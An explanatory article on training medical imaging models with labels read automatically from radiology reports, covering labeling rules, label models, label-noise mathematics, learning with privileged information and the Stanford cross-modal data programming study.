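# Training a model on labels read from data it never sees

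## How labels pass from one kind of data to another

Cross-modal weak supervision trains a machine-learning model on labels that come from data the model never receives. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "this X-ray shows pneumonia", and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Ordinarily, a person looks at each example and writes the label. In the cross-modal version, a program takes the label from another record of the same case, often a text. "Weak" refers to the labels, which are cheaper than an expert's but contain more mistakes.

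Most of the well-documented cases come from hospitals, with others from industry and sensing. In all of them, it is uncertain how much of the expert's knowledge the trained model learns, and how many of the program's mistakes it learns too. The same uncertainty arises wherever an AI system and its supervisor have different information.

### One X-ray and its report

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray from a Boston hospital. The patient had a fever and a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma, and the X-ray was taken to look for pneumonia. The radiologist had two views of the chest, the reason for the examination and earlier films for comparison. The lungs were clear. A catheter port was in the same place as before, and the bulky outline in the middle of the chest, which the radiologist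 attributed to the lymphoma, had not changed. The report ends with a short summary, called the impression: "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia."

The report then went through the labeler from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a program that marks each of 14 findings as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, where blank means that the report does not mention the finding. It marked pneumonia as positive for this patient because it matched the word and missed the negation. A model trained on this pair would receive an X-ray of a chest without pneumonia, labeled "pneumonia".

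A radiologist interprets the X-ray in light of the patient's history and writes a report, a program turns the report into a label, and a model is trained to predict that label from the pixels alone. The report is the auxiliary input, and the X-ray is the target input, the data that the trained model reads. The program is a labeling rule, which can be a short script, a heuristic or an existing model. It reads the auxiliary input and either outputs a label or abstains. In Snorkel, the open-source software most associated with the method, a labeling rule is called a labeling function. The model trained on the labels is the end model. A report label records what the report states about a finding, while an image label comes from radiologists who looked at the image itself.

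Hospitals hold enormous numbers of image-report pairs because writing a report is part of reading a scan, so the text costs nothing extra. *Weak Supervision for Science and Medicine* (Dunnmon and Ré, 2020) uses the word "exhaust" for other records that clinical work leaves behind, such as summary codes and technicians' annotations. Image labels play no part in treating the patient, so someone has to commission them. The CheXpert training set holds 187,641 studies with report labels. For image labels, Irvin and colleagues had three radiologists annotate 200 studies and five annotate another 500.

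The time it takes to read images makes the gap easy to understand. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020), who trained four medical classifiers from text reports, used a median reading time of 1 minute 38 seconds per chest X-ray in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*. At that pace, one radiologist would need about 5,100 hours, or two and a half working years, to read the CheXpert training set. With five readers per image, as in the 500-study test set, the total would be nearly thirteen working years.

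The report is available for training because a radiologist has already read those cases, but a new patient's X-ray has no report yet. Dunnmon and colleagues have in mind a model that sorts incoming X-rays by urgency before any radiologist has looked at them, so it cannot use the report as an input.

### From rules to training labels

CheXpert uses a single labeler, whereas in the Snorkel approach a clinician writes a dozen or so small rules that overlap and contradict one another. A label model then combines their outputs into one probabilistic label per case. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual kinds of rule: keyword searches, look-ups in a knowledge base, models trained for a related task, and individual crowd workers. In *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), code-generating language models write the rules, and the later steps stay the same.

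The simplest way to merge the votes is to take the majority. A label model tries to do better by estimating how accurate each rule is, and it has to do so without knowing any true labels. Write $\Lambda$ for the table of votes, $Y$ for the unknown true labels and $\theta$ for the rules' accuracies. The label model picks the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable, summing over every possible set of true labels:

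$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_Y P_\theta(\Lambda, Y)$$

Each rule's accuracy can be calculated from how often the rules agree with one another. Suppose half the cases are abnormal, and three rules that err independently are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The good rule then agrees with each poor one in 58% of cases, and the poor ones agree with each other in 52%. The three accuracies can be calculated from those three agreement rates, provided that the rules do better than chance. This condition is needed because the agreement rates would be the same if each rule were wrong as often as it is now right. Dunnmon and colleagues therefore assume that most of their rules beat chance.

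If the good rule votes "abnormal" on a report and the two poor ones vote "normal", a majority vote gives "normal". The label model instead multiplies the odds, $9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 4$, and returns "abnormal" with probability 0.8. In training, the end model's penalty on that case is a weighted average of the penalties for the two labels, with 80% of the weight on "abnormal" and 20% on "normal".

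The independence assumption is questionable. Two rules that search for overlapping words make the same mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues note that only some label models allow for this. In the cross-modal setting, the rules are also dependent because they are all applied to the same report, and writing them more carefully cannot remove this dependence. If the radiologist left out an enlarged heart, no rule can detect it, and the rules' agreement will look like evidence that the heart is normal. The label model in effect estimates how accurately the rules label the text, not the image.

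### AUROC, F1 and kappa

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of three measures that recur in this literature. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two X-rays with pneumonia scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive case scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers call a difference of 0.01 a "point". Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, warn that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning, because a clinic has to pick one threshold.

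Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, consider a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians sort the same 20 fetal heart tracings. One calls 6 abnormal. The other calls those 6 and 3 more abnormal, and both call the remaining 11 normal.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that are flagged. If we treat the second obstetrician's readings as the truth, the first has a precision of 6/6 and a recall of 6/9, so F1 is $2 \times 1 \times 0.67 / (1 + 0.67) = 0.80$. The 11 tracings that both called normal do not affect F1, which makes it useful for rare findings.

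Cohen's kappa counts the tracings that both called normal and corrects for chance agreement. The two agree on 17 of 20 tracings, or 0.85. If each had assigned "abnormal" at random at their own rate (30% and 45%), they would be expected to agree on $0.30 \times 0.45 + 0.70 \times 0.55 = 0.52$ of the tracings. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives $(0.85 - 0.52)/(1 - 0.52) = 0.69$. The same 20 tracings yield 0.85, 0.80 or 0.69 depending on the measure, so figures from different studies are comparable only when they use the same one.

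The choice of test labels matters because an end model tested against labels read from reports is credited for reproducing the mistakes in those labels. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) argues that when the test labels for public X-ray collections come from the same program as the training labels, the results can look good even though the model's clinical performance is poor.

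### Three ways a label can be wrong about the image

The rule can misread the text, as it did with the Boston patient's pneumonia label. That error is unsurprising given how the labeler performed when Irvin and colleagues checked it against 1,000 reports that two radiologists had annotated. It detected negated mentions of consolidation with an F1 of 0.981, but negated mentions of pneumonia with an F1 of only 0.750. Ambiguous words also cause wrong labels. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at images labeled "emphysema" in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays labeled by text-matching. In 86% of them, the patient had air trapped under the skin, which is also called emphysema, rather than the lung disease.

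A radiologist may also leave out something visible, because a report is meant to answer a colleague's question rather than list everything on the scan. Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020), in *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*, compared labels that neuroradiologists took from brain MRI reports with labels taken from the scans. The report labels caught 98.7% of abnormal scans, but only 69.2% of those with bleeding and 70.0% of those with hydrocephalus, an excess of fluid in the brain. The misses were mostly findings that the report did not mention at all. Radiologists tend to skip minor abnormalities when there is a major one, and they are more likely to mention brain shrinkage to a neurologist asking about dementia than to a surgeon asking about an aneurysm.

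The report can also mention something that the image does not show. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit et al., 2021) gives the example of a report that mentions "decreased pulmonary edema". The radiologist who wrote it knew from earlier studies that there had been fluid in the lungs and described what was left, but radiologists who saw only the new image marked edema as absent. Treatment can cause the same mismatch. Oakden-Rayner reviewed ChestX-ray14 images labeled as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and found that 80% showed a chest drain. Often there was no other sign of the condition, probably because the drain had worked.

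Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, measured the labeler's misreadings of reports separately from the differences between reports and images. For 1,000 chest X-ray studies, most of them abnormal, one group of radiologists labeled the images, while a second group and CheXpert's automatic labeler each labeled the reports. On whether a study was abnormal at all, the labeler matched the radiologists who read the reports with an F1 of 0.83, but those radiologists matched the ones who read the images with an F1 of only 0.69. The differences between reports and images were therefore a larger source of disagreement than the labeler's misreadings. The reverse was true for some findings, such as medical devices and foreign bodies, where the labeler matched the report readers with an F1 of 0.29 and the report readers matched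 the image readers with an F1 of 0.59.

Some cases fit more than one category. CheXpert's labeler uses only the impression, which is the report's summary. Jain and colleagues describe a report in which the radiologist noted an enlarged heart in the detailed findings but did not repeat it in the impression, so the labeler missed it. Image labels have limits too. The five radiologists who labeled the CheXpert test images did not have the patients' histories, and Irvin and colleagues acknowledge that pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, which an image can only suggest. An image label is the better reference for what the image shows, but the report may well be more accurate about what is wrong with the patient.

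Reading the reports more carefully would remove the misreadings, but the labels would still reproduce the reports' omissions and carried-over findings. Oakden-Rayner therefore doubts that labels taken from reports can ever match the images closely.

### What the supervisor sees and what the model sees

Dunnmon and colleagues illustrate their method with a rule that marks a report as abnormal if any word in it begins with "pneumo". In the Boston report, this rule would match "pneumothorax" and "pneumonia", both of which the radiologist had ruled out. It would still mark the report correctly, because the lymphoma makes the chest abnormal. A first-year medical student would interpret the report better than this rule does, but the report was written by a specialist who had the image, the earlier films and the history. The label therefore depends on both a crude rule and an expert report, and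 calling the supervision weak describes only the rule.

It also means that whether the supervisor or the model knows more depends on which part of the chain we call the supervisor. There are three possible arrangements.

The supervisor may see more than the model, as the radiologist does. Machine-learning researchers call the extra information privileged information. Sometimes it hardly affects the label. The brain examinations that Wood and colleagues labeled from the scans contained six MRI sequences on average, each highlighting different tissue. When neuroradiologists saw only two common sequences, their judgment of normal or abnormal matched the full-examination judgment in 97.8% of 250 cases. A model given those two sequences could in principle find nearly all the evidence for that label. A model cannot do the same for "decreased pulmonary edema" when the evidence is in a film it isn't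 given. It can learn at most how often images like the one it sees carry that label.

The labeler may have less information than the end model. For example, a labeler who reads only the impression section of a radiology report has a few sentences about an image that the model receives in full. Some enlarged hearts will therefore be labeled as normal in the training data. Whether the model can still learn to recognize them depends on how such errors are distributed, which is studied in the mathematics of label noise.

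The two kinds of data may also each contain information that the other lacks. This is mostly the case for models trained on labels from radiology reports, because the text includes the patient's history and comparisons with earlier films, while the image includes findings the radiologist did not mention. The labels can then be wrong in both directions. In Olatunji and colleagues' set of 1,000 studies, 239 had a normal report and an abnormal image, and 194 had an abnormal report and an image in which the reviewing radiologists found nothing wrong. Collecting more reports from the same department would not cancel out these errors if its radiologists keep omitting and carrying over the same kinds of finding.

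## When a model outdoes its labels and when it copies their errors

A model can be more accurate than the labels that trained it. Suppose radiologists' reports leave out a third of enlarged hearts, for reasons unrelated to how the X-ray looks. Two-thirds of the X-rays that clearly show an enlarged heart are then labeled "enlarged" and one-third "normal", and nothing in the pixels separates the two groups. A model trained on enough of these X-rays gives them all a score near 0.67, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags every one, including those the reports missed. But if the omissions cluster in X-rays of a recognizable kind, the model can learn to repeat them.

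### Errors that the image cannot predict

Let $a$ be the rate at which true positives get a negative label, and $b$ the rate at which true negatives get a positive one. For an image $x$, write $p$ for the true probability of the finding, $P(\text{truth}=1 \mid x)$. A positive label can arise in two ways, so

$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid x) = P(\text{label}=1 \mid \text{truth}=1, x)\,p + P(\text{label}=1 \mid \text{truth}=0, x)\,(1-p).$$

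Now assume that the errors are independent of the image given the truth: among patients who have the finding, the image gives no hint of whose label is wrong, and likewise among those who don't. The two conditional probabilities are then the constants $1-a$ and $b$, and

$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid x) = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, an image with a true probability of 0.8 gets a label score of $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$. This value of $a$ is about the share of scans with bleeding or hydrocephalus that Wood and colleagues' report labels missed.

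The formula is a straight line that slopes upward when $a + b$ is below 1, so the scores are compressed but keep their order. AUROC depends only on order, so with unlimited data a model trained on these labels ranks patients as well as one trained on perfect labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove this for a somewhat wider family of errors in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. If $a + b$ equals 1, the labels carry no information about the truth, and above 1 the ranking reverses.

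The AUROC measured against the noisy labels is much lower. Suppose 20% of patients have the finding. With the same $a$ and $b$, 36% of the positive labels and 8% of the negative ones are false, and even a flawless model would have an AUROC of only 0.78 against these labels. So independent errors in the test labels make a model look worse than it is. Oakden-Rayner warned that label errors can make a model look better than it is, but this happens only if the model can predict the errors from the image.

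### The price in cut-offs and data

The ranking stays the same, but the cut-off has to change. A label score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6$, or about 0.67, so a model with the usual cut-off misses a patient whose image implies a 60% chance of disease. To flag everyone above a true probability of 0.5, the cut-off has to be $(1 - a + b)/2 = 0.4$. If reports omit more than half of the true cases, no score can exceed $1 - a$, which is then below 0.5, so the usual cut-off flags nobody, however good the ranking is.

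Correcting the cut-off requires estimates of $a$ and $b$, which can come from a few hundred image labels. Menon and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, one can also estimate them from the scores themselves. If the finding is certainly present in some images and certainly absent in others, the highest score is $1-a$ and the lowest is $b$. They also present evidence that, without these estimates, one can optimize essentially only AUROC and balanced error (the average of the two error rates), and not F1.

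Each noisy label also carries less information. The difference in label rates between two groups of images is multiplied by $1-a-b$, while the random scatter of the labels stays about the same. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly $1/(1-a-b)^2$ times as many examples, which is 2.8 times as many when $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, and 100 times as many when $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$. At the lower rates, CheXpert's 187,641 training studies would be about as informative as 68,000 with perfect labels, still far more than its 700 studies with image labels.

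Dunnmon and colleagues argue theoretically that, under their assumptions, the end model's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number $n$ of unlabeled cases grows, the same rate as with hand labels. Even at the same rate, the model may need a constant multiple of the cases, say 2.8 or 100 times as many, to match hand labels. Hospitals with large archives often have enough.

### Errors that the image can predict

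All of this depends on the independence assumption, which real reports can easily violate. Consider a hypothetical hospital where radiologists often skip an enlarged heart when the patient has tubes in place, because the doctor who ordered the X-ray wants to know where the tubes are. Let $a$ be 0.8 for images with tubes and 0.2 for images without, and let $b$ be 0.05 for both. The tubes are visible, so the model can learn a separate line for each group:

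- An image with tubes and a true probability of 0.9 scores $0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.185$.
- An image without tubes and a true probability of 0.5 scores $0.05 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.425$.

The patient who almost certainly has an enlarged heart now ranks below one whose chance is even. Because $a + b$ is below 1 in both groups, each group on its own is in the right order. The errors appear when a clinic sorts the two groups together. No image with tubes can score above 0.20, and any image without tubes scores higher than that if its true probability exceeds 0.2. More data makes this worse, if anything, because the model estimates the wrong scores more precisely.

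The reversal happens only if some images are ambiguous. If every X-ray showed clearly whether the heart was enlarged, enlarged hearts would score 0.20 or 0.80 and normal hearts 0.05, so every enlarged heart would rank above every normal one. A cut-off of 0.5 would still miss every enlarged heart with tubes.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, work out which image-dependent errors are harmless. Their general formula is the one above, with $a$ and $b$ varying from image to image. If $a$ and $b$ are equal to each other and below one half for each image, the more likely label is still the right one, so a cut-off of 0.5 remains correct. But the ranking of images may change. For example, an image with a true probability of 0.9 and an error rate of 0.4 scores 0.58, while one with a true probability of 0.7 and an error rate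 of 0.05 scores 0.68.

The ranking is preserved when errors are most common on borderline images and become rarer as the evidence gets clearer in either direction, provided that the gap between $a$ and $b$ also changes in a certain way. A tired annotator could plausibly make errors in this pattern. To test the result, the same researchers trained classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping labels, mostly of digits that were hard to tell apart. With 30% of the labels flipped, two simple algorithms still classified 94% and 96% of test digits correctly. With 45% flipped, their accuracy fell to 69% and 81%. The result doesn't cover the tubes example, because the errors there depend on the tubes rather than on the difficulty of the image.

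Many training methods are designed to resist label errors, but they do not clearly solve the problem. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on seven medical datasets, including CheXpert, and found that performance fell substantially when label noise was high or came from real annotation. A common strategy is to keep the examples that the model fits easily early in training and treat the others as suspect. This would backfire in the tubes example, because four out of five enlarged hearts with tubes are labeled "normal", which makes the correct labels look like mistakes.

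Even a benchmark built for image-dependent errors can miss this case. In the synthetic noise that Ma and colleagues designed, the image influences which wrong class a label moves to, but they draw each image's error rate at random. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so the errors are again independent of the image.

### Why a separate input helps

A labeling rule applied to the image itself cannot meet the independence assumption. For example, if a rule marks a heart as enlarged whenever its measured width exceeds a threshold, both its labels and its mistakes are fixed functions of the pixels. A flexible enough model with enough data will learn that rule exactly, including its mistakes. A rule applied to the report, by contrast, makes many of its mistakes for reasons that leave no trace in the image, such as an unusually phrased negation.

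Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They wanted to recognize the home pages of university courses and treated each page as having two "views", the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. Their central assumption is that the two views are independent given the true class, so once we know whether a page is a course home page, we learn nothing more about its links by reading it. A rule that reads the page can then provide labels for a classifier that reads the links, and once the class is known, the rule's errors cannot be predicted from the links. Their proof uses the same constants $a$ and $b$ as above, and shows that the classifier can learn if $a + b$ is below 1 and its type of rule is learnable from randomly corrupted labels.

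Even a very poor rule can meet that condition. In Blum and Mitchell's data, 22% of pages were course pages. Suppose the word "handouts" appears on 5% of all pages, and 80% of those are course pages. A rule that labels a page positive only if it contains the word misses 82% of course pages, so $a = 0.82$, while $b$ is about 0.01. The sum is 0.83, so learning is possible but takes about 35 times as many examples.

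The independence assumption was somewhat plausible because different people write a page and the links to it. But Blum and Mitchell doubted it because their own theorem showed that, if it held, one slightly useful rule and a supply of unlabeled pages would be enough to reach any desired accuracy, which seems too good to be true of the web.

In their experiment, a page classifier and a link classifier started from 12 labeled pages and labeled new examples for each other over 30 rounds. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, possibly because links contain few words. They tested only one category, on one dataset of 1,051 pages.

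A report and an X-ray are less independent than a page and its links, because the radiologist wrote the report while looking at the image and both depend on the same patient. They would be independent only if they shared nothing relevant except whether the finding is present, but they also share its severity. A slightly enlarged heart is harder to see and easier to leave out of the report, which produces fairly harmless errors on borderline images. The report and image also share the patient's other conditions and equipment, which can produce errors like the ones with tubes.

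Even when a label is wrong only because the text was misread, the error can correspond to something visible in the image. In Oakden-Rayner's emphysema example, the air under the skin is visible on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect it and give it the label meant for the lung disease.

### Learning with privileged information

So far, the report has served only as a source of labels, but it also contains explanations, measurements and history that could help a model learn even if the labels were perfect. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) develops a way to use such information, which Vapnik first proposed in the afterword to a book. In ordinary training, each example is a pair $(x, y)$ of an input and a label. In learning with privileged information, it is a triple $(x, x^*, y)$, where the extra input $x^*$ is available during training but not when the model is used.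 *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides based on that paper, gives the example of using today's symptoms to predict a treatment's outcome in a year. For past patients, the records also show how the symptoms developed over the first three months, which can serve as $x^*$.

The original method modifies the support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. Some training examples end up on the wrong side, and the algorithm normally has to estimate from the data how far each one strays. The modified version uses $x^*$ to predict this distance, so it can identify the hard examples and does not bend the boundary to fit them. Under favorable conditions, the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples would then give the same error that otherwise requires a million. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*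 (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) gives conditions on the extra information under which such a speed-up occurs.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, proposed a simpler method that works with any type of model. They call it generalized distillation, and their running example is a biopsy image with an oncologist's report. A teacher model first learns to predict the diagnosis from the report, giving each case a probability instead of a yes or no. A student model then learns from the images, using a weighted mix of the teacher's probabilities and the original labels. The teacher can also label cases that have a report but no diagnosis, which makes the procedure very close to cross-modal weak supervision, with a trained model in place of handwritten rules. In one of their image experiments, distillation on 300 labeled pictures did not help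 the student, but the student improved significantly when the teacher labeled the other pictures in a training set of 50,000.

They also ran four small simulations to find out when a teacher is useful. Each student had 200 training examples with 50 features. The table gives the share of test examples classified correctly.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher | Student alone | Student with teacher |
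|---|---|---|---|
| The exact distance to the class boundary, while the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| The inputs without the random noise that the student's inputs contain | 90% | 68% | 70% |
| The three features that matter, the same three in every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, a different three in each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

All four teachers are excellent, but only two help the student. Those two use a rule that the student can apply to its own inputs, such as "look at these three features". The other two rely on information about each case that the student's inputs do not reveal. Lopez-Paz and colleagues attribute the last result to the student's linear form, which cannot express the right rule. A more flexible student would also struggle, because the simulation picks the three features at random for each example and $x$ does not show which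 were picked.

### Averaging over what the model cannot see

The limit on the student has an exact form. Let $z$ be whatever the supervisor knows and the model does not. A model trained to predict the supervisor's labels from $x$ can at best learn

$$P(\text{label}=1 \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\; P(\text{label}=1 \mid x, z),$$

the average of the supervisor's answers over everything that $z$ could be, given the image. Take the patient with "decreased pulmonary edema", where the radiologist had an earlier film. Suppose that among patients whose current X-ray looks like this one, 30% have an earlier film that shows fluid. Their reports yield a positive label 90% of the time, and those of the other patients 10% of the time. The model's best score is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ for all of them. It is a correct probability, but the radiologist would have said 0.9 or 0.1.

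The error caused by the missing film can be separated from ordinary uncertainty. The model's average squared error is $0.34 \times 0.66 = 0.224$. Of this, 0.09 would remain even with the film, and 0.134 comes from not having it. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) proves that, in general, this second part disappears only when the hidden input adds nothing to the prediction already possible from $x$. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) derives the matching result for the loss function used to train language models. The remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between the supervisor's answer and $z$, which measures how much $z$ reveals about the answer to someone who already has $x$. The paper also shows that the best student is on average at least as uncertain as its teacher.

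Averaging also lets a model outdo its labels. If $z$ is how a radiologist happened to phrase a sentence, averaging removes the effect of the phrasing. The noise formula with constant $a$ and $b$ describes one such case. If $z$ is an earlier film, averaging removes real knowledge about the patient. Training treats the two the same way because both cause variation in the labels that the image does not explain.

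### When the extra information helps

Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, compare a predictor that always has the privileged information with one that never does. The extra input improves the guaranteed error bound when it lowers the training error by more than the penalty for a more complex model. The predictor can then be converted into a version that works without the extra input, for instance by averaging as above, but a bad conversion can lose all of that gain.

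Labels from reports are better judged by whether the model can recover the supervisor's information from its own input. *ViCuR* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, shows that hints create no information gap if the image fully determines them, though the model still has to learn to find the evidence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, similarly calls privileged information safe when the model can reconstruct it and harmful when the model would have to memorize or presuppose it. By this standard, a radiologist's remark that the heart is enlarged is a good label because the image shows the heart's outline, but a remark that fluid has decreased since last week is a poor one because it depends on an earlier image.

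*PAST* (2026) gives an extreme case in which a teacher that always succeeds does not improve the student. The task is to write a string of digits that are either all zeros or all ones. The student picks each digit by a coin flip, so it succeeds on ten digits about once in 500 attempts. The teacher's privileged information is the last digit of an attempt the student has already made, and it succeeds every time by repeating that digit ten times. The student is not given this digit. Averaged over attempts, the teacher writes zero half the time and one half the time, so a student trained to match it still picks each digit by a coin flip.

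Hossain and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in language models solving competition mathematics. Teacher and student were the same model, but the teacher also received a worked solution. They cut off the student's attempts partway and had both teacher and student continue from that point. On attempts that had ended in failure, the smallest model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. Training on all attempts raised the smallest model's test scores by about 3 percentage points but the largest model's by only 0.14. When they trained mainly on attempts with a correct answer, the largest model gained about 3 points. This fits the theory, but the gap may not be the whole explanation, because most of the discarded attempts had hit a length limit before giving any answer and so were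 poor training material anyway.

A model may still be able to estimate extra information that it cannot see. Lopez-Paz and colleagues thought this unpromising for biopsies, since predicting a whole report from an image is probably harder than predicting the diagnosis. Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, had some success where the hidden information is simpler. They trained models to find outliers in tables of synthetic data and gave them a description of the program that had generated each table. A second network learned to reconstruct that description from the table alone, and its guesses gradually replaced the real descriptions during training. On 57 real datasets, the resulting model's performance after 650 rounds of training was statistically indistinguishable from an ordinary model's after 920.

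More privileged information does not always help. *PG-SFT* (2026) cites several studies in which stronger extra features did not produce better students, or in which teachers with privileged information biased the students' solutions. Theory can explain such failures, but Ding and Akoglu note that it gives no method for choosing useful information in advance, so researchers still choose it largely by trial and error.

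## Four medical classifiers trained from text reports

To measure how much worse a model performs when it learns from report labels, researchers need data that also has hand labels, so they can train the same network on each set of labels. Dunnmon and colleagues assembled four such datasets at Stanford: chest X-rays, knee X-rays, head CT scans, and EEG recordings for detecting seizures. They call their method cross-modal data programming.

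### The pilot

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) had tried the method earlier, in *Snorkel*, on a much smaller collection of 3,851 chest X-ray reports from OpenI, a public archive. They worked with radiologists to write 18 rules that labeled each report as normal or abnormal. An image network trained on the combined labels reached an AUROC of 0.720, against 0.762 for the same network trained on hand labels and 0.670 when it was trained on a plain average of the rules' votes. The label model, which estimates the rules' accuracies, therefore recovered a bit more than half of what the plain average had lost.

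All three networks were poor classifiers, so the pilot showed mainly that the procedure can work. It left open how the gap would change with ten times as many images, or with something other than chest X-rays.

### From a report to a training label

In the Stanford study, a clinician started with about 200 labeled reports, called the development set, and wrote rules as short Python functions. The average task had 14 rules of about six lines each. Some rules searched for medical terms, and others for everyday words that suggest normality or doubt. A few used the report's structure, such as its length, since short reports tend to be normal. Radiologists often use a stock text for a normal X-ray, so *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs* labeled normal images partly by finding the most common templates.

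An invented report reads, "Small left pleural effusion. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, so this X-ray is abnormal. This example has three rules, and the label model has already estimated how often each is right when it votes.

| Rule | Vote on this report | Accuracy | Weight $\beta_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abnormal" if "effusion" appears without "no" before it | Abnormal (+1) | 90% | 2.20 |
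| "Normal" if the report has fewer than 20 words | Normal (−1) | 65% | 0.62 |
| "Normal" if the report contains "no acute" | Abstains (0) | 85% | 1.73 |

A majority vote would be a tie. The label model multiplies the rules' odds, as in the earlier example, which amounts to adding their logarithms, such as $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. If $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the vote of rule $j$ on report $i$, the probability $\tilde y_i$ that the report is abnormal satisfies

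$$\ln \frac{\tilde y_i}{1 - \tilde y_i} = \sum_j \beta_j \Lambda_{ij} = 2.20 - 0.62 = 1.58,$$

which gives $\tilde y_i = 0.83$. The third rule adds nothing because it abstained. That wastes some information. If most normal reports contain the phrase "no acute", its absence is a hint that something is wrong.

The weights come from a model of the whole table of votes. In the form that Ratner and colleagues describe, with each square bracket equal to 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise,

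$$P_\theta(\Lambda, Y) \propto \exp \sum_i \Big( \sum_j \alpha_j [\Lambda_{ij} \neq 0] + \sum_j \beta_j [\Lambda_{ij} = y_i] + \sum_{(j,k)} \gamma_{jk} [\Lambda_{ij} = \Lambda_{ik}] \Big).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ controls how often a rule votes, $\beta_j$ controls how often it is right, and $\gamma_{jk}$ controls how much two related rules agree for reasons other than the true label. The label model fits these parameters, together written $\theta$, to the observed votes.

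Leaving out the $\gamma$ terms can make the accuracy estimates badly wrong. Ratner and colleagues imagine ten rules. Five are right 99% of the time and err independently, while the other five always vote identically and are right half the time. A model that treats all ten as independent rates the five identical rules as perfect and the five good ones as no better than chance, because independent rules could always agree only if they were all perfectly accurate. Snorkel therefore searches the votes for related pairs before it estimates accuracies.

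The label model never uses true labels, but clinicians use them to improve the rules. According to a 2019 preprint of the study by Dunnmon and colleagues, the clinicians compared the combined labels with the development set, revised the rules and repeated the cycle until the improvements tapered off. At the study's reading time for chest X-rays, labeling the set's 200 images would add more than five hours of work, about as much as writing the rules.

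### Filling the gaps

Sometimes every rule abstains. For example, none of the three rules above votes on a longer report that describes "blunting of the left costophrenic angle", a common sign of fluid around the lung, so the label model has nothing to combine. The Stanford team extended Snorkel by training a text network on the reports that do have labels, then using it to score all the reports. If "blunting" often occurs in reports that also mention an effusion, the network can learn that the word suggests an abnormal X-ray.

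They used an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. Write $r_i$ for the report, $f_a$ for the text network with parameters $w_a$, and $\ell$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. The network's training minimizes the expected penalty under the label model's probabilities, and its outputs become the new labels:

$$\hat w_a = \arg\min_{w_a} \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde y_i}\big[\ell(f_a(r_i; w_a), y)\big], \qquad \tilde y^{a}_i = f_a(r_i; \hat w_a).$$

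The end model $f_t$ then learns from the image $x_i$ in the same way:

$$\hat w_t = \arg\min_{w_t} \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde y^{a}_i}\big[\ell(f_t(x_i; w_t), y)\big].$$

The expected penalty discourages overconfidence. If the label for our invented report stays at 0.83 and the end model gives the X-ray a score of $q$, the penalty is $-0.83 \ln q - 0.17 \ln(1-q)$. It is lowest at $q = 0.83$, where it equals 0.46, and rises to 0.79 at $q = 0.99$.

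Training the LSTM takes computing time, so Dunnmon and colleagues skipped it when the rules seemed good enough. They trained it only if the label model covered fewer than 90% of the development reports or had an AUROC below 0.90 on them. By this test, both X-ray tasks needed the LSTM, while the head CT task did not.

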